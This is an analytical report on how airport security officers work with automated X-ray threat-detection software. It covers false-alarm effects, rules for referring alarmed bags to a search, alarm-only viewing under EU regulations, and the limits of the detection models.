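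The mixed group did no better with knives than the group that saw only miscues, although it saw half as many miscues. The researchers suggest that officers who saw only miscues learned that if the framed object was harmless, something else in the bag was dangerous. The mixed group could not draw that conclusion, and neither can officers at an airport, because nearly every bag with a false alarm contains nothing dangerous.

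Officers in all the groups accepted true alarms far more often than false ones. They also found many of the bombs that the machine missed. The machine flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, so the officers' detection rate of 90 per cent means that they found at least 60 per cent of the unflagged ones. In the 2022 experiment, officers found only 40 per cent of the unflagged bombs when electronics were screened separately, and 18 per cent when electronics were left in the bag. The machine's hit rate was the same in that experiment, so the difference is most likely because the bombs in the 2025 images were easier to recognise.

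Miscues have misled students much more than officers. Huegli and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students searched greyscale images for knives. Frames around the knives helped, especially when the machine was reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the frame was in the wrong place. One possible reason is that they lacked training. Another is that their machine was meant to detect knives, so a frame in one place gave them reason not to expect a knife elsewhere. The officers in 2025 knew that their machine was meant to detect explosives and that its alarms gave them no information about knives. They also had colour images, which make prohibited items easier to find.

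Marking an object's location helps when the mark is right. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared an aid that circled the suspicious object with one that put a border around the whole image, and people made better use of the circle. When Goh removed the aid for the second of two sessions, people who had worked with it found targets better than those who had never had it, and those who had used a reliable circle had the greatest advantage. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent longer looking at the targets, which may have taught them what to look for.

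### Officers, students and trust

Officers may differ from students both in how they search and in how they use a machine's help. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified officers with 31 students on greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half the participants had a machine and could choose at any time between no help, a warning about the whole bag and a frame around the suspicious object. The machine was 75 per cent reliable: it never missed a target, but it raised false alarms and miscues.

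The machine improved the students' *d′* from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the officers' unchanged at about 2.3. Even so, the officers complied with 76 per cent of alarms, compared with 58 per cent for the students, and their reliance was also higher, at 96 per cent compared with 88. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that officers used the machine to confirm decisions they had already made, while students used it as a guide.

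High compliance on an easy task may show only that the officer and the machine are both good at it. Officers found more of the guns and knives themselves, so they would have agreed with more of the correct alarms even if they had ignored the alarms. And because this machine never missed a target, it was always correct to clear a bag without an alarm, and trained officers would do that more often anyway. The unchanged *d′* supports this reading.

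Participants in the same study rated their trust in the machine on a 12-item questionnaire with statements such as "The system is reliable". Officers and students gave similar ratings. Students who expressed more trust also complied more, with a correlation of 0.56. Among officers, the correlation was −0.06, and trust was also unrelated to reliance.

That result comes from only 12 officers, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The 2022 experiment used the same questionnaire with 59 officers and again found no significant correlation. The largest correlation was −0.22, between trust and compliance with true alarms, which would mean that more trusting officers accepted slightly fewer true alarms. A sample of 59 makes a strong positive relationship unlikely but cannot rule out a weak one. In the 2025 experiment, the type of wrong alarm changed officers' behavior but not their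 trust, which averaged about 3 out of 7 in every group.

Several things could weaken the link between what officers say about a machine and what they do with its alarms, and the most important is probably how clear the image is. Someone who recognises the item in the image will stop a bomb or clear a jar of food whether or not they trust the machine. Their opinion of the machine has much influence only when the image leaves them in doubt. Students are in doubt more often than officers, which fits the stronger correlation among students.

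The questionnaire is also too general because it produces a single score for the whole system. An officer may reasonably believe both that the machine rarely misses a bomb and that most of its alarms are false. This officer would rely heavily on the machine when it raised no alarm but comply with few of its alarms, and a single score cannot predict both behaviors.

Trust might matter more if people could choose whether to use the machine. Drzakowski gave 253 students an optional automatic screener in a simulated checkpoint, and treats deciding to use such a system as separate from deciding to monitor it for errors. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, three of the 15 officers who had the machine worked without its help throughout. At a checkpoint, the machine's frames appear on the screen whether or not the officer wants them. An airport that wants to know which officers dismiss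 true alarms will therefore learn little from asking them how much they trust the machine, and would do better to test them with known threats.

### Teaching officers about the software

Officers might judge alarms better if they understood how the software reached them. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) tested this idea in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, using an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), which recognises objects such as guns and knives. They randomly assigned 33 officers to receive either basic or detailed information about the software. The officers then took a knowledge test and explained X-ray images in which the software had made correct or incorrect suggestions. The explanations were meant to reveal each officer's *mental model*, or idea of how the software behaves and why it makes mistakes.

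Officers who received the detailed information knew more facts about the software, but they were no better at explaining its suggestions and did not trust it more. Within that group, officers who liked dealing with technology trusted the software more than the others did. The researchers think that detailed information may raise trust among officers who like technology and lower it among those who don't. However, the evidence is only a correlation within half of a small sample, and people who like technology may simply tend to trust it more.

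The experiment included so few officers that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the gap between knowing facts about the software and explaining its decisions is plausible, because an officer can learn that it compares shapes with those in its training images and still not know why it put a frame around a particular umbrella. Staufer and colleagues propose discussing examples of the software's decisions with officers, or letting them practise with it on a computer or at work. Their experiment did not measure whether better understanding would help officers accept true alarms and dismiss false ones, which is what matters for security.

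### From the simulator to the checkpoint

Threats were far more common in these studies than at an airport, as is usual in such research. They appeared in half of the images in 2019, 12.5 per cent in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2025. CASRA estimates that explosives appear in about 1 or 2 per cent of checkpoint images, counting simulated ones. If a machine with the standard setting from the 2020 experiment flagged simulated explosives as reliably as real ones, about 4 to 8 per cent of the alarms an officer saw would be true, compared with about 30 per cent in the experiment. If compliance keeps falling with the share of true alarms, officers at work will dismiss a larger share of true alarms than officers at a simulator. The prevalence effect would also make this more likely. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints for a similar reason.

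The one comparable result from an airport does not support the most pessimistic version of this prediction. The San Francisco operators of the 1990s dismissed about one in eight true alarms, compared with 42 to 54 per cent in the 2022 experiment. But the San Francisco test was small and involved hold baggage screened on CT machines, and its simulated bombs may also have been easier to recognise.

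In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, experts placed the alarm frames on the images by hand, in positions that seemed realistic, instead of using a working detection system. With real software, the same kinds of groceries and toiletries tend to set off the alarm repeatedly. Officers who work with one machine for months can learn which items trigger it and may recognise a typical false alarm at a glance. Hand-placed frames may not follow this pattern, in which case the experiments would underestimate how well officers dismiss false alarms. It is less clear whether familiarity would also help with true alarms, since officers would also find it easier to dismiss a bomb that resembles a typical false alarm.

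The officers worked in quiet rooms and had 15 seconds for each image, a limit that many airports also apply. However, they had no growing queue and did not have to send colleagues more bags to search, pressures that would encourage officers to clear alarms. They also knew that a mistake in the simulator could not kill anyone, whereas at an airport that danger would encourage them to stop bags. The experiments cannot show which pressure is stronger.

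The studies are not independent of one another. Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of all five experiments with professional officers. CASRA supplied the images and the simulator for the 2025 experiment, and its researchers advise airports to search every bag that triggers an alarm. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the papers include findings in officers' favour, but no separate team appears to have repeated the experiments with its own images. The officers in the 2022 experiment were 28 years old on average and nearly half had less than a year's experience, while those in the 2025 experiment averaged about 41. This may partly explain differences between the two sets of results.

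None of the four experiments that measured detection gave officers images from the newer CT machines, which may make true alarms easier to recognise. CT should also produce fewer false alarms. Airports and manufacturers told the researchers that false alarm rates could soon drop below 5 per cent. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a hit rate of 80 per cent and simulated explosives in 1 or 2 per cent of images, about 14 to 25 per cent of the alarms an officer sees would be true. That is a great improvement on 4 to 8 per cent, but still lower than the 30 per cent at which officers in the 2020 experiment dismissed half of the true alarms on difficult explosives.

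## Should an officer be allowed to clear a bag alarm from the image alone?

Automatic referral, where every bag that triggers an alarm is searched, catches more bombs than letting officers clear alarms from the image, because it prevents them from dismissing true alarms. It also leads to searches of many more harmless bags. For cabin bags, the experiments support automatic referral wherever officers dismiss a large share of true alarms. Letting officers decide makes more sense for hold baggage, where opening a bag is slow and expensive.

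In 2019 CASRA reported that officers in some countries judge cabin-bag alarms from the image, while other countries send every alarmed bag straight to a search.

### Testing the two rules

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both rules with screening without automated alarms, in two experiments with officers from two international airports. Referral produced the best detection of the three. Its false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers thought an airport could accept it.

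Experienced officers were already good at finding complete bombs, so the machine improved only their detection of explosives alone, without the other bomb parts. Officers with less than a year's experience improved substantially on both. Sterchi, one of the researchers, separates the effects of the two rules more clearly in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019). When officers could overrule the machine, it helped only the inexperienced ones, and only with complete bombs. Detection of explosives alone rose only when officers could not overrule an alarm. Marking the right spot on the image was evidently not enough to convince officers that a plain-looking object was dangerous.

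The two groups of officers differed in both experience and familiarity with automated aids, so either could explain why one group gained more.

Another reason referral detects more bombs is that every bomb the machine flags counts as stopped. Referral could do worse only if officers became much less careful with the remaining bags. An airport needs to know how many more bombs referral stops and how many more harmless bags officers have to open.

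### How much detection do dismissed alarms cost?

The joint hit rate is the share of bombs that the machine and officer stop together. Let *H* be the machine's hit rate, *C* the share of true alarms that officers accept, and *R* the share of unflagged bombs that officers clear. Then

on-screen resolution: joint hit rate = *H* × *C* + (1 − *H*) × (1 − *R*)

automatic referral: joint hit rate = *H* + (1 − *H*) × (1 − *R*)

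Both formulas end with the same term, which covers the bombs that the machine misses and an officer finds. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves *H* × (1 − *C*), so the extra bombs found through referral are exactly those that the machine flags and officers would have dismissed.

In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, *H* was 0.75 throughout. With electronics screened separately, *C* was 0.58 and *R* was 0.60. With electronics left in the bag, *C* was 0.46 and *R* was 0.82.

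The same reasoning applies to harmless bags. The machine flagged about 10 per cent of the images that contained no prohibited item. (The 9 per cent given earlier also covers images with guns or knives but no bombs.) Officers dismissed most of these false alarms, and each of those bags would need a search if every alarm were referred.

| | Electronics screened separately | Electronics left in the bag |
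|---|---|---|
| Bombs stopped, on-screen resolution | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs stopped, automatic referral | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless bags stopped, on-screen resolution | 9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless bags stopped, automatic referral | 18% | 13% |

The referral figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that officers would treat bags without an alarm as they did in the experiment. But officers who no longer had to judge alarms might give the other images more attention, or might come to feel that the machine had taken over the job. The calculation also assumes that whoever opens the bag finds the bomb.

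Sending bags with dismissed alarms for a search would have raised detection by 31 percentage points in one condition and 40 in the other, and added about nine searches per hundred harmless bags. A bag whose alarm an officer had dismissed was still about four times as likely to contain a bomb as a bag picked at random. Airports already swab some randomly chosen travellers who have set off no alarm, and a dismissed alarm is a stronger reason for a check.

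These gains are large because the bombs in that experiment were hard to recognise. In the 2025 experiment on miscues, officers working with a machine detected at least 90 per cent of the bombs, so referral could have added at most 10 percentage points. But an airport cannot choose which kind of bomb it will face, and referral protects most against the kind that officers are worst at recognising.

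The table is also relevant to whether travellers should have to unpack their electronics. Huegli and colleagues point out that leaving electronics in the bag speeds up unpacking and reduces the number of items to screen. With on-screen resolution, however, it lowers detection from 54 to 39 per cent. An airport that left electronics in the bag and adopted referral would stop 80 per cent of the bombs, compared with 54 per cent at one that kept separate trays and let officers clear alarms. It would search 13 per cent of harmless items instead of 9 per cent, but it would have fewer items to screen, so the difference per traveller would be smaller.

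### The case for discretion

An officer can often see what an object is, while the software measures only its physical properties. A block of cheese may set off an alarm, but an officer can see it lying beside bread and fruit. Knowing everyday objects helps officers in other ways too. Sterchi found that when experimenters got officers to change how readily they called something a threat, those who were good at recognising everyday objects detected more threats of an unfamiliar kind.

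Officers in the 2022 experiment dismissed about nine in ten false alarms, and each dismissal would have spared a traveller a search. If every US checkpoint used a machine like the one in that experiment and officers could not dismiss alarms from the image, nine extra searches per hundred bags would add up to about 190 million a year. At three minutes each, those searches would occupy more than 5,000 full-time officers. Each traveller searched would also lose at least three minutes and some privacy.

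If one bag in a million held a bomb, officers would have to open between 230,000 and 280,000 extra harmless bags for each extra bomb they stopped, which would take roughly 11,000 to 14,000 hours. The extra searches may still be worthwhile, but the National Academies committee on false alarms in hold baggage warned that resolving these alarms may draw staff away from work that would detect or deter other threats.

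Letting officers use discretion has also worked reasonably well outside the simulator. The San Francisco operators dismissed only one true alarm in eight, and an airport whose officers did the same would gain much less from referral than the table suggests.

### Queues at the search table

Extra searches do not slow a checkpoint in proportion to their number. In *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016) simulated a checkpoint where bags move from station to station and wait whenever the next one is busy. They took the model's settings from an experiment with officers and an analysis of checkpoint work. According to CASRA, they simulated 192 combinations of officer group, machine false alarm rate and time needed to resolve an alarm with a trace detector. Each combination ran for 200 simulated hours, and testing them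 all in a live trial would have taken about six years.

The checkpoint handled fewer passengers as the machine's false alarm rate rose. It handled more when alarms took less time to resolve and when the officers themselves raised few false alarms. According to CASRA, a spreadsheet would not have been enough because a single trace test may delay nobody, unless it takes an officer away from searching bags and a backlog builds up.

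A small example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a lane screens 200 bags an hour, and a single officer at the search table needs three minutes for each bag, which allows 20 searches an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where bags arrive at random and some searches take longer than others, the average wait before a search is

wait = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average search time and *u* is the share of the time that the officer is busy. If 3.5 per cent of bags need a search, seven arrive each hour and wait less than two minutes on average. At 9 per cent, 18 arrive, the officer is busy 90 per cent of the time, and the average wait is 27 minutes. At 13 per cent, 26 arrive, which is more than one officer can search, and the queue keeps growing until a colleague helps.

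An airport that switched to referral without adding staff could therefore stop a lane, and its managers would be tempted to lower the machine's sensitivity. The remedies are more officers to check bags, faster checks or a machine with fewer false alarms. CT should help reduce false alarms. If a machine flagged 5 per cent of harmless bags and officers would have dismissed nine-tenths of those alarms, referral would add between four and five searches per hundred bags, half as many as in the table.

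### Why hold baggage works differently

Airports screen hold baggage in levels. At level 1, a machine scans each bag, and bags without an alarm normally continue to the aircraft. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, notes that some of them do so without any officer seeing the image. At level 2, an officer in a remote room examines the images of alarmed bags and clears those that look harmless. If the officer remains suspicious, the next steps can include, according to CASRA, another scan with a different kind of X-ray machine, a trace test, a check by a dog, finding the passenger, and opening the bag.

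On-screen resolution is the normal rule for hold baggage because there are so many alarms. CASRA put the false alarm rate in 2019 at about 35 per cent for older machines, which take flat images, and 15 per cent for CT, with both types handling about 1,500 bags an hour. An older machine would therefore send about 525 harmless bags an hour to an officer, and a CT machine 225. Opening them all, at three minutes each, would take 26 people working without a break for each older machine and 11 for each CT machine.

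Three minutes is also too low an estimate for a hold bag. At a checkpoint, the bag's owner stands a few metres away and can answer questions and repack. With a hold bag, staff have to take it off the conveyor, open it without its owner and return it to its flight. If they need the owner, somebody has to find that person in the terminal. So resolving an alarm from the image saves much more time for a hold bag than for a bag at a checkpoint.

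The officer's task in hold-baggage screening is also better suited to working from an image than the task in cabin screening. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) reports that hold-baggage officers see only alarmed bags and look for complete bombs, which trained officers recognise well. Cabin officers must also find explosives without the other bomb components, and in the experiments they dismissed these far more often than complete bombs.

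CT can make that judgement easier. In the 2019 study, officers detected bombs about equally well in flat images and in rotatable CT images, although the CT images were less sharp. They took two to four seconds longer on each CT image, but CASRA calculated that this stage would still handle 36 to 49 per cent more bags because there would be fewer alarms. In 2026 CASRA reported a study in which 51 hold-baggage officers saw flat and rotatable images of equal quality. The rotatable images improved detection substantially and were particularly useful for complicated bags.

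Better images weaken the case for referral, because officers who recognise more bombs dismiss fewer true alarms. But CT also produces fewer false alarms, so referral would require fewer searches. At a checkpoint, where a search is quick, that reduction may matter more than the better images. In hold baggage screening, even a CT machine's alarms would overwhelm an inspection room if officers could not clear most of them first.

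### Combining officers and software on real airport images

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared similar rules on 33,819 X-ray images from working checkpoints at a hub airport. The researchers work for an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and for a Beijing company. They collected the decisions that more than 100 officers had made on these images, then ran the images through software that recognises prohibited objects. An expert then judged whether the officers' decisions and the software's results were correct.

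The researchers used these records to work out what two rules for combining the software's and officers' decisions would have achieved. Under "reject-priority", which is automatic referral, the software's alarms are final and officers examine only the bags it passes. Under "clear-priority", officers examine only the bags the software flags and may clear them, while the rest go through. The table uses the researchers' counts, with a correction to the clear-priority row.

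| | Prohibited items missed (minimum) | Hit rate (maximum) | Harmless bags stopped | Images officers examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 840 | 90% | 1,224 (5%) | 33,819 |
| Software alone | 339 | 96% | 4,952 (20%) | none |
| Reject-priority | 0 | 100% | 5,697 (23%) | 20,579 |
| Clear-priority, corrected | 1,179 | 86% | 479 (2%) | 13,240 |

Under clear-priority, an officer's decision to clear a flagged bag is final. Huang and colleagues report a hit rate of 96 per cent for this rule, with 339 misses, but they count as caught another 840 items that the software flagged and the officers cleared. Those items would have passed. When they are counted as misses, clear-priority misses more items than officers working alone, not fewer as the reported figures suggest. Its advantages are that officers examine fewer images and open very few harmless bags.

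The perfect score for reject-priority is no more reliable. The results have no category for items that both the officer and the software missed, so every miss count in the table is a minimum. If the two had missed items independently, both would have missed about 38. The true number is probably higher, since an item that is hard for an officer to see may also be hard for software to recognise.

Of the 8,288 prohibited items the software flagged, officers working without it had cleared 840, about one in ten. Referral would have stopped those 840 items but also required searches of 4,473 more harmless bags. Officers would have spent 4,600 fewer minutes looking at images, but at three minutes a search, the 5,313 extra searches would have taken about 15,900 minutes. Huang and colleagues leave out search time when they describe both rules as faster than officers alone.

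These results are weak evidence about bomb detection. Power banks accounted for 82 per cent of the bags officers stopped, and cosmetics, liquids, lighters and batteries for most of the rest. About a quarter of all the bags contained something prohibited, so 63 per cent of the software's alarms were true, whereas an explosives alarm at an airport is almost always false. Knives, tools and other rare items made up less than 2 per cent of what officers stopped. The software was worse than officers at recognising these items, so a hit rate that counts a knife the same as a power bank makes it look safer than it is.

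The officers also made their decisions without seeing the software's alarms. Some of them might have stopped the bag if they had seen a frame around a power bank, and officers might have been less careful when they saw no frame. Huang and colleagues recommend reject-priority for passenger aviation and clear-priority for busy places such as metro stations at rush hour. Their recommendation for aviation fits the evidence on explosives, if the airport has enough staff to open the bags.

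### Stricter instructions and graded alarms

An airport can also let officers clear alarms on screen but limit their discretion. TSA, for example, has a set protocol for clearing hold-baggage alarms this way. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) evaluated such a protocol in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* and concluded that it could further improve officers' detection with CT images. For cabin bags, Hügli and colleagues advise clear instructions where fewer than half of the alarms are true, which is the case at every airport that looks for explosives.

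One such instruction would be to send an alarmed bag to a search unless the officer can say what the framed object is. The officer could still clear the jar of food, but could not clear an object merely because it does not look like a bomb. Officers can probably follow this instruction, because Sterchi found that they can change how readily they call something a threat when asked. It is less certain that they would keep following it after months of false alarms, with a queue in front of them.

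The machine could also show how strong an alarm is, so that strong alarms go straight to a search and officers judge the weak ones. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested graded alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 per cent of bags held a prohibited item. The software displayed either a plain "danger" or "safe", or one of four messages that also indicated its confidence. In the version that was right 80 per cent of the time, 63 per cent of plain alarms were true. With graded messages, 77 per cent of strong alarms and 44 per cent of weak ones were true, so the grades helped distinguish true alarms from false ones.

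Graded alarms did not reliably help people. When the software was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time, detection was similar with graded and plain alarms. When it was right 90 per cent of the time, people with graded alarms did worse than people with plain ones, and worse than the software alone. Zhou suggests that the additional messages confused people when following the software would have been enough.

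That finding is only suggestive, because it comes from 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software, which may make people look more useful than they are. The experiment's "automated decision" mode hid the images judged safe and left the flagged ones to the participant, so it was not automatic referral. Zhou did not compare detection in that mode with detection in the other formats. The experiment also did not test a rule that sent strong alarms to a search and left only weak ones to the person at the screen.

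## What happens when officers see only the bags a machine has flagged?

Under alarm-only viewing, officers see only the images of bags that raise an alarm. They have far fewer images to study, but they cannot catch anything the machine misses. Hold-baggage screening often works this way already. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the British scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection, states that machines meeting the European hold-baggage standards introduced since 2015 are certified for alarm-only viewing. Cabin bags are harder, because officers must also find guns, knives and other objects that an explosives detection system does not recognise. A second kind of software now looks for those objects.

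### How software learns to recognise a knife

A steel knife and a steel spoon have the same density and effective atomic number, so an explosives detection system cannot tell them apart. An automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) can, because it recognises objects mainly by shape.

Most APIDS use a convolutional neural network, a program containing many adjustable numbers. Its first layers respond to small patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a blade or a pistol grip. Engineers train the network on X-ray images in which people have drawn a box around each prohibited item and labelled it. The network produces its own boxes and labels for each image, and the training software measures how far these are from the correct ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, engineers test the network on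 images it was not trained on.

CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), which covers ten manufacturers, says that a network needs hundreds or even thousands of images of each type of item. Scanning real weapons in real bags takes a long time, so some manufacturers also insert images of weapons into images of harmless bags. *OneFocus*, by Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), explains that simply blending the two pictures does not work. Where objects overlap, the X-rays pass through both, so the transmitted fractions multiply. If a weapon lets through 20 per cent of the beam and the clothes around it 50 per cent, together they let through 10 per cent, whereas averaging the pictures would give 35 per cent. Wen and colleagues used multiplication to make 3,000 artificial images. CASRA warns, however, that a network might learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the weapon.

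The network also gives each box a confidence score, for example between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, as in explosives detection. Prohibited items are usually much more common in training images than at a checkpoint, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of such alarms are true. Most manufacturers do not show officers the score by default, so a doubtful object may get the same kind of box as an obvious gun.

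All the manufacturers told CASRA that their systems would not keep learning while in use. Almost every bag is harmless, so a system that learned from daily results might eventually stop raising alarms. Most manufacturers instead use feedback from airports to improve the software and release an update after any necessary recertification.

### Where recognition breaks down

The manufacturers that disclosed figures to CASRA reported hit rates above 80 per cent for almost all types of item, and often above 90 per cent. Their false alarm rates averaged less than 5 per cent. Each company chose its own test items, so the figures are only a rough guide and do not show which product is best. Typical false alarms also differ from those in explosives detection. A metal support inside a bag can look like a knife, and a mobile phone can look like a power bank.

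Academic tests are more open, but their results are often hard to compare too. Past studies often used only a few collections of images, some of them private, or divided the same collection into training and test images in different ways. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) ran ten detectors on six public collections under the same conditions.

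Cani and colleagues list overlapping objects among the main difficulties. A flat X-ray image superimposes everything in the bag, so few outlines are clear when the bag is tightly packed. Their comparison used only flat, single-angle images, while the products that have passed European tests run on CT scanners, which separate objects by depth. Overlap should therefore matter less at checkpoints with CT scanners, although CASRA notes that CT images have lower resolution.

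Changing the scanner can also reduce accuracy, because images from different models differ in resolution and other respects. One of the six collections contains images from three scanners, so researchers can test how a change of scanner affects a detector's accuracy. Most manufacturers told CASRA that their software needed no special calibration after installation, which suggests that small differences between machines of the same model matter little. But an APIDS that works well on one scanner model still needs separate testing on another.

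Items absent from the training data are a more fundamental problem. Wen and colleagues say that conventional detectors generalise poorly to new types of contraband. They propose a model trained on 52,124 pairs of images and written descriptions, covering 28 categories of item. They report that it also performs well on images from other sources, but recognising a familiar item in an unfamiliar image is easier than recognising a weapon that nobody has labelled. Another approach is to flag anything unusual. A few manufacturers told CASRA in 2023 that they already offered this.

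### What European rules allow

For about ten years, European law has allowed software to check bag images in place of an officer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) required either an officer to view each cabin-bag image or "auto clear software" to analyse it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which applied from April 2023, is stricter. If a checkpoint uses an ordinary X-ray machine, an officer must view every image. If it uses an explosives detection system, either an officer must view each image or APIDS must analyse it. An airport may therefore use alarm-only viewing for cabin bags if both an explosives detection system and APIDS check them.

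Under the 2023 rules, a bag that sets off an explosives alarm must go through another screening method, which amounts to automatic referral. However, on machines installed before July 2023 and used without APIDS, officers may still clear these alarms from the image if they can tell what the object is. After an APIDS alarm, officers only need to satisfy themselves that the bag is safe, which could allow on-screen alarm resolution.

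The regulation creates three standards for APIDS, but a separate decision that is not public sets their requirements. Readers of the published text therefore cannot tell what hit rate Standard 1 requires, which items it covers, or whether meeting it is enough for alarm-only viewing. Two manufacturers say it is enough. Smiths Detection (2026) advertises "true alarm-only viewing" with its Standard 1 product, and SeeTrue (2026), a software company, makes a similar claim for its own.

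### From approval to the checkpoint

The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's APIDS in October 2024. Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm* reports that a Dutch research organisation had tested it against Standard 1 and additional national requirements. The Netherlands certified SeeTrue's software in April 2025. *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints* (Dharma, 2025) reports that Germany's federal police certified the Smiths product later that year, also against Standard 1 and further national requirements.

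The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, runs a shared testing programme for security equipment. Its July 2026 list (ECAC, 2026) contains two products that meet Standard 1, SeeTrue's (added on 7 January) and Smiths Detection's (added on 10 April). Each entry specifies the scanner models, software versions and trays to which the result applies. Both companies describe this as ECAC certification, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and leaves both to national authorities.

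Frankfurt is the clearest example of an airport using APIDS. In January 2026, Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* announced that the airport was introducing the software, "a first in Europe". Passenger Terminal Today reported that it was running on more than 50 CT scanners across all the terminals and that officers made the final decisions about the items it detected. This does not quite settle whether officers still see images without an alarm, but Fraport's description of the software as helping staff to evaluate images suggests that they do.

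SeeTrue claims that some airports already use its software for alarm-only viewing and have seen "immediate gains in throughput". The company does not name them, and no airport appears to have confirmed publicly that it screens cabin bags this way.

### What the officer's second look is worth

Alarm-only viewing removes the officer's override for unflagged bags. To see what that costs, let *m* be the share of prohibited items that the machine misses, and *q* the share of those that an officer would catch on the image. Then

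detection lost through alarm-only viewing = *m* × *q*

Suppose 1,000 bags each contain a knife. Officers working without software would catch 800 of the knives. The software would flag 900 of the bags, and an officer who saw the images of the other 100 would catch 60 more knives. In this example, officers allowed to clear alarms from the image would dismiss one true alarm in ten.

| | Every alarmed bag searched | Officers may clear alarms |
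|---|---|---|
| Officers see every image | 960 knives stopped | 870 knives stopped |
| Officers see only flagged images | 900 knives stopped | 810 knives stopped |

In this example, alarm-only viewing stops more knives than officers working without software, but always 60 fewer than the same software would if officers saw every image. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that alarm-only viewing improves on an airport's old system, even though the airport would be giving up some of the software's potential benefit. When officers may clear alarms, alarm-only viewing stops 810 knives, compared with 800 without software, so almost all of the improvement disappears.

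Alarm-only viewing lets through fewer additional threats when the software is better. If the software missed only 20 knives in 1,000 and officers could catch 60 per cent of those, alarm-only viewing would let through 12 more knives than having officers view every bag. The increase would also be small if officers rarely noticed what the software missed. In the Swiss experiments on explosives alarms, officers found from 18 per cent to at least 60 per cent of the unflagged bombs, and the figures for guns and knives may differ. In the Chinese airport records that Huang and colleagues analysed, alarm-only viewing would have let through the 339 items that officers had stopped but the software missed, about 4 per cent of the items recorded.

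Reliance on the software could lower *q*. In a Swiss experiment, CASRA tracked officers' eye movements as they searched images of cabin bags, including how long they looked at threats with and without APIDS. The results may show whether *q* falls, but CASRA has not published them. If officers hardly search images without a frame, viewing every image adds little protection, and an airport would lose less by switching to alarm-only viewing.

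### Fewer images and faster lanes

Suppose a lane screens 200 bags an hour and APIDS flags 5 per cent of them. Under alarm-only viewing, the officer judges ten images an hour instead of 200, and can spend longer on each.

Threats are also more common among flagged bags than among all bags. If one bag in 1,000 contains a knife and the software flags 90 per cent of the bags with knives, nearly 2 per cent of flagged bags contain a knife, compared with 0.1 per cent of all bags. That should weaken the prevalence effect, but the cry-wolf effect could remain because 98 per cent of the alarms are false.

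Judging by the hour-long screening experiment described earlier, making the work less monotonous may improve officers' comfort more than their detection. An officer who waits six minutes between images may also get bored with waiting, unless the airport sends images from several lanes to one screen.

Manufacturers promise faster lanes, but neither SeeTrue nor Smiths Detection has supported its announcement with measurements. The promise is plausible where bags wait for an officer to study the image. Officers would also no longer search harmless bags that the software had passed. But if the queue forms at the search table, faster image review only brings bags there sooner, and the software's false alarms add to the searches.

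Airlines and manufacturers also hope to need fewer officers. Lufthansa Group (2023) argued that modern technology could replace missing staff in the medium term. Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software* quotes a promise of "higher throughput with less headcount". But if an airport cuts officers in proportion to the drop in images, each officer has as many images to judge as before and no extra time for the doubtful ones.

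### Keeping officers in practice

Officers learn to read X-ray images largely through practice. *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (2025), a Polish study that did not involve APIDS, cites earlier findings that officers need more than half a year at work to become experienced. In the example above, an officer at a single lane who saw only flagged bags would need 20 hours to see as many images as officers now see in one hour.

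Pooling images from 20 lanes would give officers as many images as before, but with less variety. They would see mostly bags containing something that resembled a weapon, and very few of the ordinary bags that teach them what harmless clutter looks like. This would matter most if the software failed, because officers would have to go back to searching every image, with a full queue and little recent practice.

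No published study appears to have measured whether officers lose skill when they see only flagged bags. Hold-baggage officers already work this way and still recognise bombs well, which is somewhat reassuring, but they look for fewer kinds of threat. Regular simulator practice with both ordinary and dangerous bags could replace some of the lost experience.

### Threats that are not on the list

When both kinds of software are in use, the machines check for explosive materials and the shapes of listed objects. An officer may notice something that fits neither description but looks wrong, such as an ordinary device with a part that does not belong. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody would see that image unless something else in the bag raised an alarm.

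Software also repeats its mistakes. If it misses an object in one lane, it is likely to miss that object in every lane with the same software and scanner, whereas an object that one officer misses may be noticed by a colleague. Manufacturers can retrain a network when they learn of a new threat, and the Chinese manufacturer Nuctech claims that it can respond within weeks, according to Bahic's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. But somebody has to discover the threat first, and the updated software may need new tests before an airport can use it.

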